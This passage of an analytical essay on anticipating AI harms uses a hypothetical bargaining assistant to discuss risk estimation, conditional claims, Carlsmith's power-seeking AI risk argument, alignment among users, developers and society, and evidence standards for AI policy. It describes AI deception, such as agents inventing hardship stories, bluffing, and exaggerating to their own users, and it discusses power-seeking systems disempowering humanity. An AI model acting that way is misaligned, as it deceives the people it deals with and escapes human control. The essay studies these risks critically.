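Harm may also depend more on the person than on the session. Suppose the 10,000 sessions came from 200 enthusiasts who used the assistant 50 times each, and that some kinds of people, such as those who never check a listing, are much more likely to be harmed. The developer has then in effect observed only 200 people, and by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of such users could still come to serious harm. Another analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, fewer than two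 each, which is a much better spread. But those people had all chosen to use a programming agent, and adding more sessions would not correct for that.

### Harms that need most people to have an assistant

Some harms can't appear in data on assistants already in use, because they don't happen until assistants are common. Suppose sellers of a bicycle ask $75 and will accept $65. An assistant gets it for $65, while a buyer who doesn't haggle pays $75. If 5% of buyers have assistants, sellers have little reason to change their prices. If 80% have them, sellers might ask $85 to leave room for haggling, and accept $75.

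The developer's logs would look the same in both markets, since the assistant would still get $10 off. But its users would now be paying what people who don't haggle used to pay, and everyone without an assistant would be paying $10 more than before. Most of the loss would fall on this second group, who don't appear in anyone's logs. A study comparing users with non-users would find that users pay $10 less and might report this as a benefit of the assistant.

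Collecting more sessions wouldn't help, because the chance of harm, p, depends on the share of buyers who have assistants. Ten thousand sessions in a market where that share is 5% put an upper limit on p in that market, and ten billion would give a much tighter one, but neither puts any limit on p where the share is 80%. The rule of three assumes that future sessions will be like past ones, and they wouldn't be if the share changed that much.

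The same is true of sellers losing trust in buyers and of sellers' assistants colluding on prices. Marketplaces have better data for detecting such changes, such as asking prices for similar goods in different towns over several years. A developer who wanted to use those data would have to arrange it before release, because once assistants are common, it may be too late to record what sellers asked before.

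## Turning evidence into a conditional claim

An analyst writing about a market where most buyers have assistants has to state the conclusion as a conditional, such as "If most buyers had assistants, sellers would raise their asking prices." That is a respectable claim, but people tend to forget the condition and remember only the prediction about prices.

### How "if" becomes "is"

Nordmann named this mistake "foreshortening the conditional" in 2007. A foreshortened conditional begins with a development that might happen and ends with a consequence that demands action now, as though the development were certain. In his clearest example, he accepts that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version is that anyone who doubts that research can achieve immortality within some relevant period is complicit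 in murder.

The first sentence is about a treatment that doesn't exist, but the second assumes that somebody is withholding it. The second also accuses sceptics who doubt the research, rather than people who refuse to provide the treatment, and it asserts that they are guilty of murder where the first only asked a question. Nobody has offered evidence that ageing can be stopped, yet people now seem to have a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

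In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache noted that he doesn't attribute the second sentence to anyone. He does quote the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between saving a life through medicine and saving it by defeating ageing. So the example is useful for showing how the slide works, but it is weaker evidence of how often people make it.

Nordmann's other main example comes from a real document, the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. The minutes reported that paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and that at a similar rate of progress they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, so speech at 150 words a minute, or roughly 750 letters, is about 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed kept growing twentyfold every four years, as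 it had between 2002 and 2006, patients would reach that figure in 2013. If it grew by the same 38 bits every four years, they would reach it after 2600. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which kind of growth to expect, and someone who remembers only "by 2020" won't think to ask which kind the date assumes.

He contrasts these cases with global warming. People also said that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if current trends continued. But they used that conditional to ask whether the trend was real and how to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

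Both enthusiasts and critics can leave the condition out of a claim about bargaining assistants. Researchers can reasonably investigate whether sellers would stop believing any stated limit if most buyers' assistants bluffed. A critic who says "Assistants are destroying trust, so regulators must ban bluffing" omits that condition. A developer also omits a condition when warning that any delay would deny poor families the expert negotiator that everyone else will have. A simple check is to delete the "if" clause and see whether the available evidence supports what remains.

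### Whether the future uses up ethical attention

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people shouldn't waste it on far-fetched futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains. The electrodes relieved tremors and depression but also had disturbing effects on mood and movement. He thinks these patients deserved attention first.

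King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), treat speculation as a problem of justice, because time spent on imaginary problems is time not spent on famine or unequal health care. They think "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world, distracted people from whether existing nanomaterials were toxic. They also say that arguments about the moral status of embryos have crowded out other questions about stem cells, such as whether donors give proper consent. The stem cell example supports their case less well, because researchers really do destroy embryos to obtain some stem cells. It shows that attention is limited, but not that speculation uses it up.

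Roache answers that some unlikely futures would be so good or so bad that somebody should work out which ones to pursue and which to avoid. She says we would be horrified if a rescue team refused to look for a child trapped in a cave because it probably wouldn't find the child alive. King and colleagues reply that if children are trapped in several caves and there aren't enough rescuers, the team should start where it is most likely to succeed.

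Expected cost accounts for both the size of a harm and its probability by multiplying them. Suppose a developer knows that its assistants will waste $2 million of users' money next year by buying things they already own. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that sellers' assistants will learn to collude to keep prices high, which would cost buyers $1 billion. The expected cost of collusion is $10 million, so it deserves more attention even though it probably won't happen.

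The calculation depends on the 1% estimate. If reasonable estimates ran from one in ten to one in a million, the expected cost could be anywhere from $100 million to $1,000, and the developer couldn't rank the two problems. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* raises this difficulty about nanotechnology. When people know too little about a danger to give it a meaningful probability, the usual tools of risk analysis don't work. Roache's argument is therefore a good reason to find out more about a possible disaster, but it doesn't show that every imaginable disaster deserves study. King and colleagues point out that any chemical made in a laboratory might conceivably destroy the ozone layer, but that isn't a sensible reason to ban chemistry.

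Sometimes we don't have to choose between present and future problems. Roache gave bacteria resisting every antibiotic as an example of a future problem worth preparing for. King and colleagues answered that resistance was already killing people, so developing alternatives would help both now and later. They settle on a middle position that allows speculation but weighs each possibility by its likelihood and its potential harm or benefit. A developer's policy on bluffing is a similar case, because agents already invent stories to get a lower price, and a rule that deals with this will also matter when there are more agents.

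Lazar thinks the complaint about attention is wrong. Whether work on one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question that can't be settled in advance, and future harms might be worse than present ones. He also gives an example in which he thinks anticipating harm helped. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, and the harm so far has been smaller than their writing might have led people to fear. The warnings probably helped, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the researchers had overestimated it, and we can't tell those explanations apart from his example.

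The charge is still a reason to choose carefully which futures to study, because nobody can study them all, but it isn't a reason to ignore the future altogether. A developer has to decide how its assistant will haggle before releasing it, so thinking about bluffing takes little effort away from other work. Spending the same effort on whether assistants should inherit property would be much harder to defend.

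### Hype

Some critics also object on moral grounds that an ethicist who warns about a powerful technology has to agree with its makers that it is powerful, and so may advertise it. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype". Lazar replies that a claim about what would follow if a technology had a certain capability can't plausibly add to hype, and that an accurate description of recent progress may sound exaggerated.

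His second point is fair, but his first overlooks Nordmann's. A careful conditional can turn into hype when somebody repeats it without the condition. A headline such as "AI agents will outwit human shoppers" would alarm readers and please the companies that sell the agents. An ethicist can't control headlines but can put evidence of failure beside the warning. A paper about unequal bargaining assistants could mention in its summary that an agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard he already had.

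### Claims that may not make sense

Nordmann's remaining charge is that some claims about radically changed human beings are unintelligible. He argues that we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we can't judge whether a transformed humanity would be better off. For example, he asks whether a world with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King would be better, or whether they might start fighting one another. People avoid the difficulty by breaking a human being into separate functions and asking for more of each, such as a longer life or a faster memory. But this treats a person as a machine with adjustable parts, so it doesn't answer the original question.

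Roache set this charge aside, saying in a note that the problem arguably doesn't exist. The charge does seem too strong as a general rule, since people who have never had children can talk sensibly about whether parenthood would change them for the better, even if they get it wrong. It also hardly affects the bargaining assistant, whose users in 2029 will be the same kind of people as today's and will still be able to say whether they paid too much for a lamp.

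This objection is stronger against claims about a lifelong assistant that shapes what its user wants. Suppose a developer predicts that people who grow up with one will be more satisfied with their lives. If the assistant also taught them what to find satisfying, higher survey scores wouldn't show that their lives were better. An analyst would need a standard that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as whether people can still make difficult decisions without it.

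### Hazards instead of predictions

In Lazar's own method, the analyst stays within the technological horizon and looks for particular features of a system that affect whether outcomes are good or bad, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. Lazar calls these features affordances, meaning that they make some outcomes more likely without making them inevitable. A complete claim about an affordance includes the feature, the setting in which it acts, the outcome it makes more likely, and a point at which someone could intervene.

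In symbols, the core of the claim is

P(O | F, S) > P(O | not F, S)

where O is the outcome, F is the feature and S is the setting. The left-hand side is the probability of the outcome in that setting when the system has the feature, and the right-hand side is the probability when it doesn't. Both can be small. If instant replies between sellers' assistants raise the chance of collusion from 2% to 6%, they are a serious hazard, though collusion remains unlikely.

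A conditional claim leaves room for human choice. Lazar criticises earlier writers who assumed that because the internet could trap people in echo chambers, it would. When a claim is about affordances, readers can ask who could change the feature or the setting. For instance, a marketplace could remove instant replies without banning assistants by delaying every reply by an hour.

The weakness of conditional claims is that almost any feature makes some bad outcome slightly more likely. An analyst could list 50 hazards of a bargaining assistant without helping anyone decide which to fix. Each claim therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size and a comparison with a realistic alternative design. Hazards also don't simply add up, because a feature's effects can offset each other. Instant replies might help sellers collude but also let buyers compare ten offers in a minute.

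### The bargaining assistant, link by link

One hazard in the specified market is that some people will have better assistants than others. In Lazar's form, the claim might read:

*If bargaining assistants of unequal skill become common in this market, and nobody shows users what similar goods have sold for, then money will tend to move from people with weaker assistants to people with stronger ones, and most of the losers won't notice. The developer could intervene before release by building price comparisons into the assistant.*

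The analyst should then say how well the evidence supports each link.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on a stronger model get better prices | Measured | Project Deal assigned models at random |
| They also do so among strangers, with the models of 2027–2029 | Extrapolated | The traders in Project Deal were colleagues, and both models will be out of date |
| People keep a weaker assistant for long enough for the losses to matter | Assumed | Nobody has followed users of rival assistants over time |
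| Most of them don't notice | Assumed | The ranking test in Project Deal was too small to settle it |
| Price comparisons would help them notice | Assumed | The developer can test this before release |

Only the first link is a measurement. The price gap from Project Deal is not evidence of how long people keep a bad assistant, so it would be careless to cite it as support for the whole claim.

The claim also contains two kinds of assumption. The first, that nobody shows users comparable prices, is part of the "if". It doesn't need to be probable, because the claim is about what happens in that case. The second, that most users don't notice, is part of the conclusion, so it needs evidence. Analysts sometimes move an awkward assumption from the conclusion to the condition. This can produce a claim like "If people don't notice that they are losing money, they will lose money without noticing",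 which is true but doesn't help the developer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Sometimes people need the probability of the whole outcome, for example to decide how much money to spend on preventing it. One method is to write the argument as a series of premises and give each a probability. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example in AI safety.

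Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain by having power over people. The table gives his premises in shortened form, and each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column comes from superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023.

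| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
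| **High-impact failures:** some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's reasons for doubt are often more informative than his figures. He gives the incentives premise 80% partly because collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. He gives high-impact failures 65% because smaller accidents would probably come first and might prompt a response. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks damage on that scale is still very far from the end of human control. Thorstad, who doubts that capable agents would seek power whatever their goals, would presumably reject the alignment premise. A reader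 he persuaded to lower that premise from 40% to 10% would get an overall probability of 1.3%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't say in the report which premises he had changed. Even if he had become certain of both timelines and incentives, the total would have been only 9.9%, so faster progress in AI can't be the whole explanation. He must also have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

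### Three ways the multiplication goes wrong

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Each extra premise lowers the overall probability, as each extra condition does in a forecast, and people exaggerate the effect because they hesitate to assign very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any premise can't give a six-premise argument more than about 26%, however strong the evidence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

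In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a person trying to look modest will give every premise about 50%, so three premises come to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, whatever the subject. He suspected that this explained much of Carlsmith's result. Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a version that has only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions, so their agreement isn't independent support for his estimate. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

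Soares also suggested applying the same reasoning to survival. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers are competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%. The same caution in estimating that made catastrophe look unlikely now makes survival look unlikely. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. If survival were certain when all three held and had a 50% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival would be about 61% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5).

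Carlsmith maintains that some arguments do need many steps. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. But it is hard to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground as Carlsmith but separates the claim that systems will have the wrong goals from the claim that they will seek power. Someone who would give the combined claim 60% might give each part 70%, which multiplies to only 49%. Analysts can check for this by also estimating the combined claim directly and comparing the two results.

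**Correlated premises.** Multiplying the probabilities of several premises is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, and such probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the probability that all three are true is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, because the truth of one premise is evidence that people are handling AI badly, which makes the others more likely. Carlsmith recommends making such a common cause a premise of its own.

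The superforecasters' answers may show a similar effect. Multiplying the figures in the table gives 0.2%, but their overall probability was 1%. A gap like this can appear when someone combines a group's answers to each premise separately and then multiplies the results. For example, if one forecaster gives each of two premises 90% and another gives each 10%, the averages are 50% and multiply to 25%. But the forecasters' own totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

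A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises in Carlsmith's argument were false. He mentions that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. The right addition depends on how likely catastrophe would be if the argument failed, which has a probability of about 95% on his figures. If catastrophe had a 2% chance in that case, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7%. With a 10% chance, the total would be 14.6%, and most of the risk would come from routes the argument doesn't describe.

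A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed too high. This is a useful test of any low total probability, because people who are comfortable doubting each premise may be much less comfortable with how confident those doubts make them that the conclusion is false.

### Ranges, and the premise that matters most

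Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He took this as a reason not to put much weight on any single number. Giving a range is therefore more honest than giving one estimate, but the range is more useful if the analyst also explains what causes it.

Dividing the total by any one of his probabilities shows what the total would be if that premise were certain. Certainty about incentives would raise it only to 6.4%, but certainty about either alignment difficulty or disempowerment would raise it to 12.8%. Comparing his answers with other people's can show where they disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about timelines, incentives and alignment, but replacing his 40% for disempowerment with their 5% alone cuts his total to 0.6%. So they disagreed mostly about whether people could contain a system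 that had already done great damage, and better evidence about how fast AI is improving might not bring them much closer.

The claim about unequal bargaining assistants can go through the same process. The figures below are guesses, for illustration.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2029 a fifth of buyers in the market use an assistant | 20% | 40% | 60% |
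| Nobody shows them what similar goods have sold for | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| People with stronger assistants pay at least 5% less for similar goods | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Most people with weaker assistants don't notice | 25% | 60% | 90% |

Multiplying the four central figures gives 9%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.9%, and multiplying the highest gives 34%, though all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless their errors are related.

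Nine per cent is the forecast probability that all the premises hold, which a regulator might want when comparing this problem with others. But the claim began with "if", and the first two premises belong to that condition. Given those two, the probability of the rest is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. The developer should use the 45% because it is choosing whether to build in price comparisons, and that choice matters only if assistants spread and nobody else provides the comparisons. Quoting 9% to the developer would make the hazard look five times smaller than it is for that decision. If the public were told 45% without the condition, they would be getting a conditional probability presented as a forecast.

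The 45% also has a range, from 15% to 81%. Varying only the price gap moves it between 36% and 54%, while varying only whether people notice they have a weak assistant moves it between 19% and 68%. The developer would therefore learn most from measuring whether people notice, which a larger follow-up to Project Deal could do.

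## Judging the outcomes and deciding what to recommend

Even if an analyst were sure that people with weaker assistants would pay more without noticing, they would still need moral standards to judge whether anyone had wronged those people. To recommend what the developer should do about it, they would also need a way to choose before the evidence is complete.

### Finding the moral issues

Brey looks for moral issues at three levels. A technology is a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atoms. An artifact is something people make with those techniques, such as a reactor, a bomb or a smoke detector. An application is a particular way of using or configuring an artifact. At the first two levels, an issue can come from what the thing is, from effects it has in nearly every use, or from possible uses so dangerous that people should ask whether to make it.

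At the technology level, a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so any product that uses one can mislead people. At the artifact level, a bargaining assistant negotiates for its user and keeps the user's top price secret. At the application level, the analyst specifies who is using the assistant, on whom and why, which reveals more specific problems. Haggling over a dealer's tenth bicycle of the week seems harmless, but an assistant that never gets tired or embarrassed can wear down someone who must sell by Friday to pay the rent by sending her a slightly better offer every hour.

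The level at which a problem arises affects the remedy. A developer can fix a fault in the assistant itself by redesigning it, but a cruel use may need only a limit, such as one offer a day to each seller. Someone who wants to ban bargaining assistants because fraudsters would use them has to show that those uses are bad enough to count against making the assistants, as with nerve gas, one of Brey's examples.

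To find the issues, Brey compares each description with a list of widely accepted principles in four groups: preventing harm, protecting rights, distributing things justly, and promoting well-being and the common good. A word like "privacy" is too vague to check against a product, so the analyst first states what would have to be true for people to have it. Brey describes information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself. For the bargaining assistant, the analyst can then check whether the user can see, correct and delete what the assistant has recorded about how much they will pay. At a second stage, the analyst assesses how serious and how likely each issue is, and which ones conflict, as the user's privacy does with the seller's interest in the truth.

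Brey admits that no list is complete, and recommends also reading the literature, asking the people affected and consulting one's own moral intuitions. His own list includes trust but not honesty. An analyst who used only this list would record a lie that damaged trust between buyers and sellers, but could miss a lie that nobody discovered.

A list of principles works best when there is a fairly definite product to judge against it. De Jong recommends assessing outcomes once a technology is close to use. For technologies at an earlier stage, she would examine what they mean to people, including who is making promises about them. The bargaining assistant is close enough to the market for its outcomes to be assessed. The assistant that advises one person for life exists mainly as a vision so far, so De Jong's approach to earlier technologies suits it.

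### Whom the assistant may favour

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act on the right goals or values, and AI researchers often picture it as one person giving goals to one machine. Gabriel and colleagues think this leaves out too many people, so they describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes everyone who doesn't use the assistant. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms someone without benefiting anybody. The table applies their eight cases to the second-hand market.

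| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It exaggerates a bicycle's merits so that the user will raise the limit and it can finish the job |
| Assistant | Society | It talks the user into posting a false complaint about a seller who refused its offer |
| User | Society | It invents a hardship story and gets $10 off |
| Developer | User | It steers the user towards listings that pay the developer a fee |
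| Developer | Society | The developer advertises ruthless assistants, and sellers stop trusting any buyer |
| Society | User | It has to reveal the user's top price to every seller |
| Nobody | User | It crashes after agreeing a price, and the sale falls through |
| Nobody | Society | It ignores sellers who write in imperfect English, though their goods are just as good |

Gabriel and colleagues are less worried about cases where users gain at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protection might deprive a company of valuable data and make its product unprofitable, but it wouldn't make the product unethical.

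The word "disproportionately" matters because an assistant has to favour its user somewhat to be any use as a negotiator. Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", but a developer can't work out from that phrase how much loyalty is too much. They doubt that the developer should decide by adding up gains and losses in each case, partly because people have rights that other people's gains don't override. They would instead set the limit using principles that came from a fair public process and that people with different views could accept. Until someone runs such a process for negotiation, the developer has to guess which principles it would produce.

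### May the assistant bluff?

Many people would start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. Gabriel and colleagues explain harm as injury to particular people, or a setback to important interests in which they have rights. In the bicycle case, the seller would like to know that the user would pay $80 but has no right to know it, so the assistant does no wrong by keeping it secret or by offering $55. It does do wrong if it says that the user can't afford more than $55, because a seller's claim not to be deceived is much stronger than any claim to a particular price.

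"My user won't go above $55" is harder to judge. Lawyers treat such statements as posturing, users could say it themselves, and an assistant that isn't allowed to say it is in one respect a worse negotiator than its user. But private sellers haven't agreed to the lawyers' convention. Those who haggle least are the most likely to believe the statement, so they would tend to be the ones who lose money. The developer is also choosing for millions of conversations, and if sellers stop believing stated limits, a buyer who really has only $55 won't be able to convince anyone.

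The best policy for this service is therefore to let the assistant refuse to reveal a limit but not let it state a false one. It can say "I can offer $55," which is true and does not reveal the user's limit. The user loses something under this policy, and the developer could measure how much by simulating sales before release.

Under one influential guideline, assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. That doesn't settle the question, because the researchers who proposed it valued honesty mainly for its good effects. On their view, a bluff that pleased the user and that the seller never discovered might be acceptable. Gabriel and colleagues think honesty may also matter for its own sake. They also object that the guideline gives no satisfactory answer when helping one person harms another, as is normal in a negotiation.

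The seller isn't the assistant's client, so the assistant doesn't owe her the best price or advice about what the bicycle is worth. When she asks a question, including whether she is talking to software, it should answer truthfully or openly decline to answer. It should keep any agreement it makes and stop messaging her if she asks. It should also ask about an obvious mistake, such as a $75 bicycle listed at $7.50, as a decent buyer would.

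Honest dealing seems worth a small loss to users, but if a developer lost most of its customers to rivals whose assistants bluff, its honest assistant would protect very few sellers. A rule for the whole marketplace would avoid this problem, so advising one company isn't enough.

### When the standards change

These judgements rely on what people now think about bluffing, and assistants could change that. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, call effects on moral norms, social roles and identities "soft impacts". They argue that studies of future technology give these much less attention than effects on health, the environment and safety. Privacy, for example, may matter less in a society where personal information is widely available. Philosophers call this kind of shift techno-moral change. An ethicist who judges a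 technology of 2040 by the morality of 2026 may be using standards that few people will still hold by then.

Boenink and colleagues try to anticipate it by writing scenarios in three steps. Their scenario covers medical experiments on people in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030, but the steps also work for the bargaining assistant.

The analyst begins by describing the technology and the current beliefs, practices and rules that bear on it. For example, people tolerate bluffing about a top price, think worse of inventing a hardship, and expect a liar to feel at least a little awkward.

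The second step is to generate controversies. The analyst starts from what enthusiasts promise, adds the kinds of objections people raised to earlier technologies, and works out how each side would reply. In this case, enthusiasts promise everyone an expert negotiator. Some critics would object that the advantages cancel out if both sides have one, and others that the assistants deceive sellers. Defenders would probably reply that everybody knows assistants exaggerate, so nobody is really deceived. Critics could answer that, by this reasoning, lying becomes more acceptable the more the assistants do it.

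Finally, the analyst judges which settlement is most plausible. People might come to ignore anything an assistant says about its limits, as they ignore the crossed-out "was $99" on a price tag, and a bluff about those limits would then be trivial. Or marketplaces might attach a verified limit to each offer, which would make the same bluff a kind of fraud.

Brey objects that this method predicts which issues people will argue about and how they will settle them, when an ethicist should find out which issues matter and how people ought to settle them. Some important problems never cause a debate because the technology hides them. For example, few people will notice if assistants favour sellers who reply instantly. Some debates also rest on mistakes, such as a rumour that assistants can read sellers' bank balances. The objection applies directly to *Developing scenarios of moral controversies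 concerning new biomedical technologies*, a project that matched historical cases with controlled speculation about medicine. The project's hypothesis was that researchers could plausibly predict future moral controversies if they had a fairly clear idea of what would be feasible.

Brey is right that a prediction can't replace a moral argument, but it can be a premise in one. Whether a false statement deceives anyone depends on what listeners have learned to expect, so an ethicist needs some idea of the conventions of 2029 to judge that year's bluffs. Predicting conventions also helps to identify present standards that depend on circumstances assistants could remove. This is a smaller version of Lazar's question about which moral theories would fail under transformative AI. An ethicist can also ask something the three steps leave out, which is whether the people who lose by the new convention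 would accept it if they knew how it had come about. If sellers accepted bluffs only because complaining had never worked, their acceptance would count for little.

### Who should take part

Developers now settle many of these questions in private. They choose the rules that a model must follow in training, and the people who rate its replies may be very different from the people it later deals with. Averaging the ratings also tends to favour the majority's view. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?" They suggest involving representative samples of the public, or the communities most affected, in writing the principles. De Jong distinguishes "impact-makers", who can shape a technology, from "impact-takers", who cannot but will probably feel its effects. Sellers who have never used an assistant are impact-takers, and a developer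 that consults only its customers will miss them.

Ordinary people may struggle to imagine the harms of a product that doesn't exist. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stories help. Its 45 participants filled in a form describing the intended use, benefits and possible harms of an imagined AI system. One group filled it in directly. A second group first read short stories, written by a language model, in which such a system helped or hurt someone. A third group discussed the stories with simulated experts before filling in the form.

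The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, 79% of the harms fell into just three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Several types, including cultural harms and political and civic harms, appeared only in the discussion group. To measure how widely the answers were spread, the researchers used Shannon entropy,

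H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i. H is 0 if every answer is of one type, and about 4.09 if all 17 types are equally common. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion. These numbers are easier to interpret as 2^H, the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, which is about 5, 8 and 13.

The difference is large, but the participants came from a university and mostly had technical backgrounds, so they weren't typical of the public. The two people who sorted the answers by type of harm agreed only moderately. The stories described harms, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read. The study measured the range of harms people thought of, so a group that imagined many far-fetched harms would have scored well.

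A developer could try the method with people who sell bicycles and furniture online, then ask a different group how likely and how serious each suggested harm is. The sellers should also see the resulting design and have a chance to object to it. Otherwise they would have no influence over how the developer used their ideas.

### How much evidence to demand first

People who agree about what would be wrong can still disagree about when to act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, a bill about the dangers of advanced AI models. One argument for waiting is that a rule based on a mistaken forecast can be expensive and hard to repeal.

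*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours whatever is easy to observe. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes rule out only a chance of disaster above about 28% per flight (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05).

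Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't make it false.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For AI, process rules could require developers to register their models, report incidents and write down their risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process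 rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. When companies have no duty to keep records, they have a motive to avoid keeping them, since lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a hazard can be shown to a jury.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also wants a registry, evaluations and incident reports. They mainly disagree about whether governments should require these things now. Casper and colleagues have the better case, though they may underrate the burden. They call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible if registering only means filling in a form. Storing every message that a bargaining assistant exchanges is a heavier burden, and part of it falls on sellers who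 never agreed to it. A developer could reduce this burden by keeping offers and prices for all sales but full messages only for disputed ones.

Process rules could still come too late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to start with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves governments very little time to pass the stricter laws.

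### Triggers and resilience

People can decide now what would make them act later, instead of choosing between acting early and acting late. In a trigger-based commitment, they specify an observable condition and the action they will take if it is met. AI developers usually choose a capability as the condition. For example, a company might promise to add extra security before it releases any model that can plan a cyberattack unaided, and then test each new model for that ability.

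Other triggers depend on conditions in society. RAND, an American research organisation, ran 26 crisis games between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business leaders and others. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses cross a threshold.

For some harms of bargaining assistants, the share of sales that assistants handle would be a better trigger for action than capability. Assistants can already bluff, but sellers will stop believing buyers only when bluffing assistants are common. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to build a remedy. If the share doubles every four months, trust collapses at 40%, and a remedy takes a year to build, the trigger has to be 5%, because the share will double three times during that year. If the share doubled every three months, the trigger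 would have to be 2.5%, when few people would take the problem seriously.

Triggers should appeal to both sides of the dispute about evidence. Bommasani and colleagues want a blueprint of policy responses to different social conditions, which is close to a list of triggers. Casper and colleagues call that goal unworkably vague. A trigger with a number, a deadline and a named person who must measure that number would address their objection.

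Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that such policies focus on prevention and neglect how institutions would coordinate if prevention failed. He proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance on shared procedures and places to meet.

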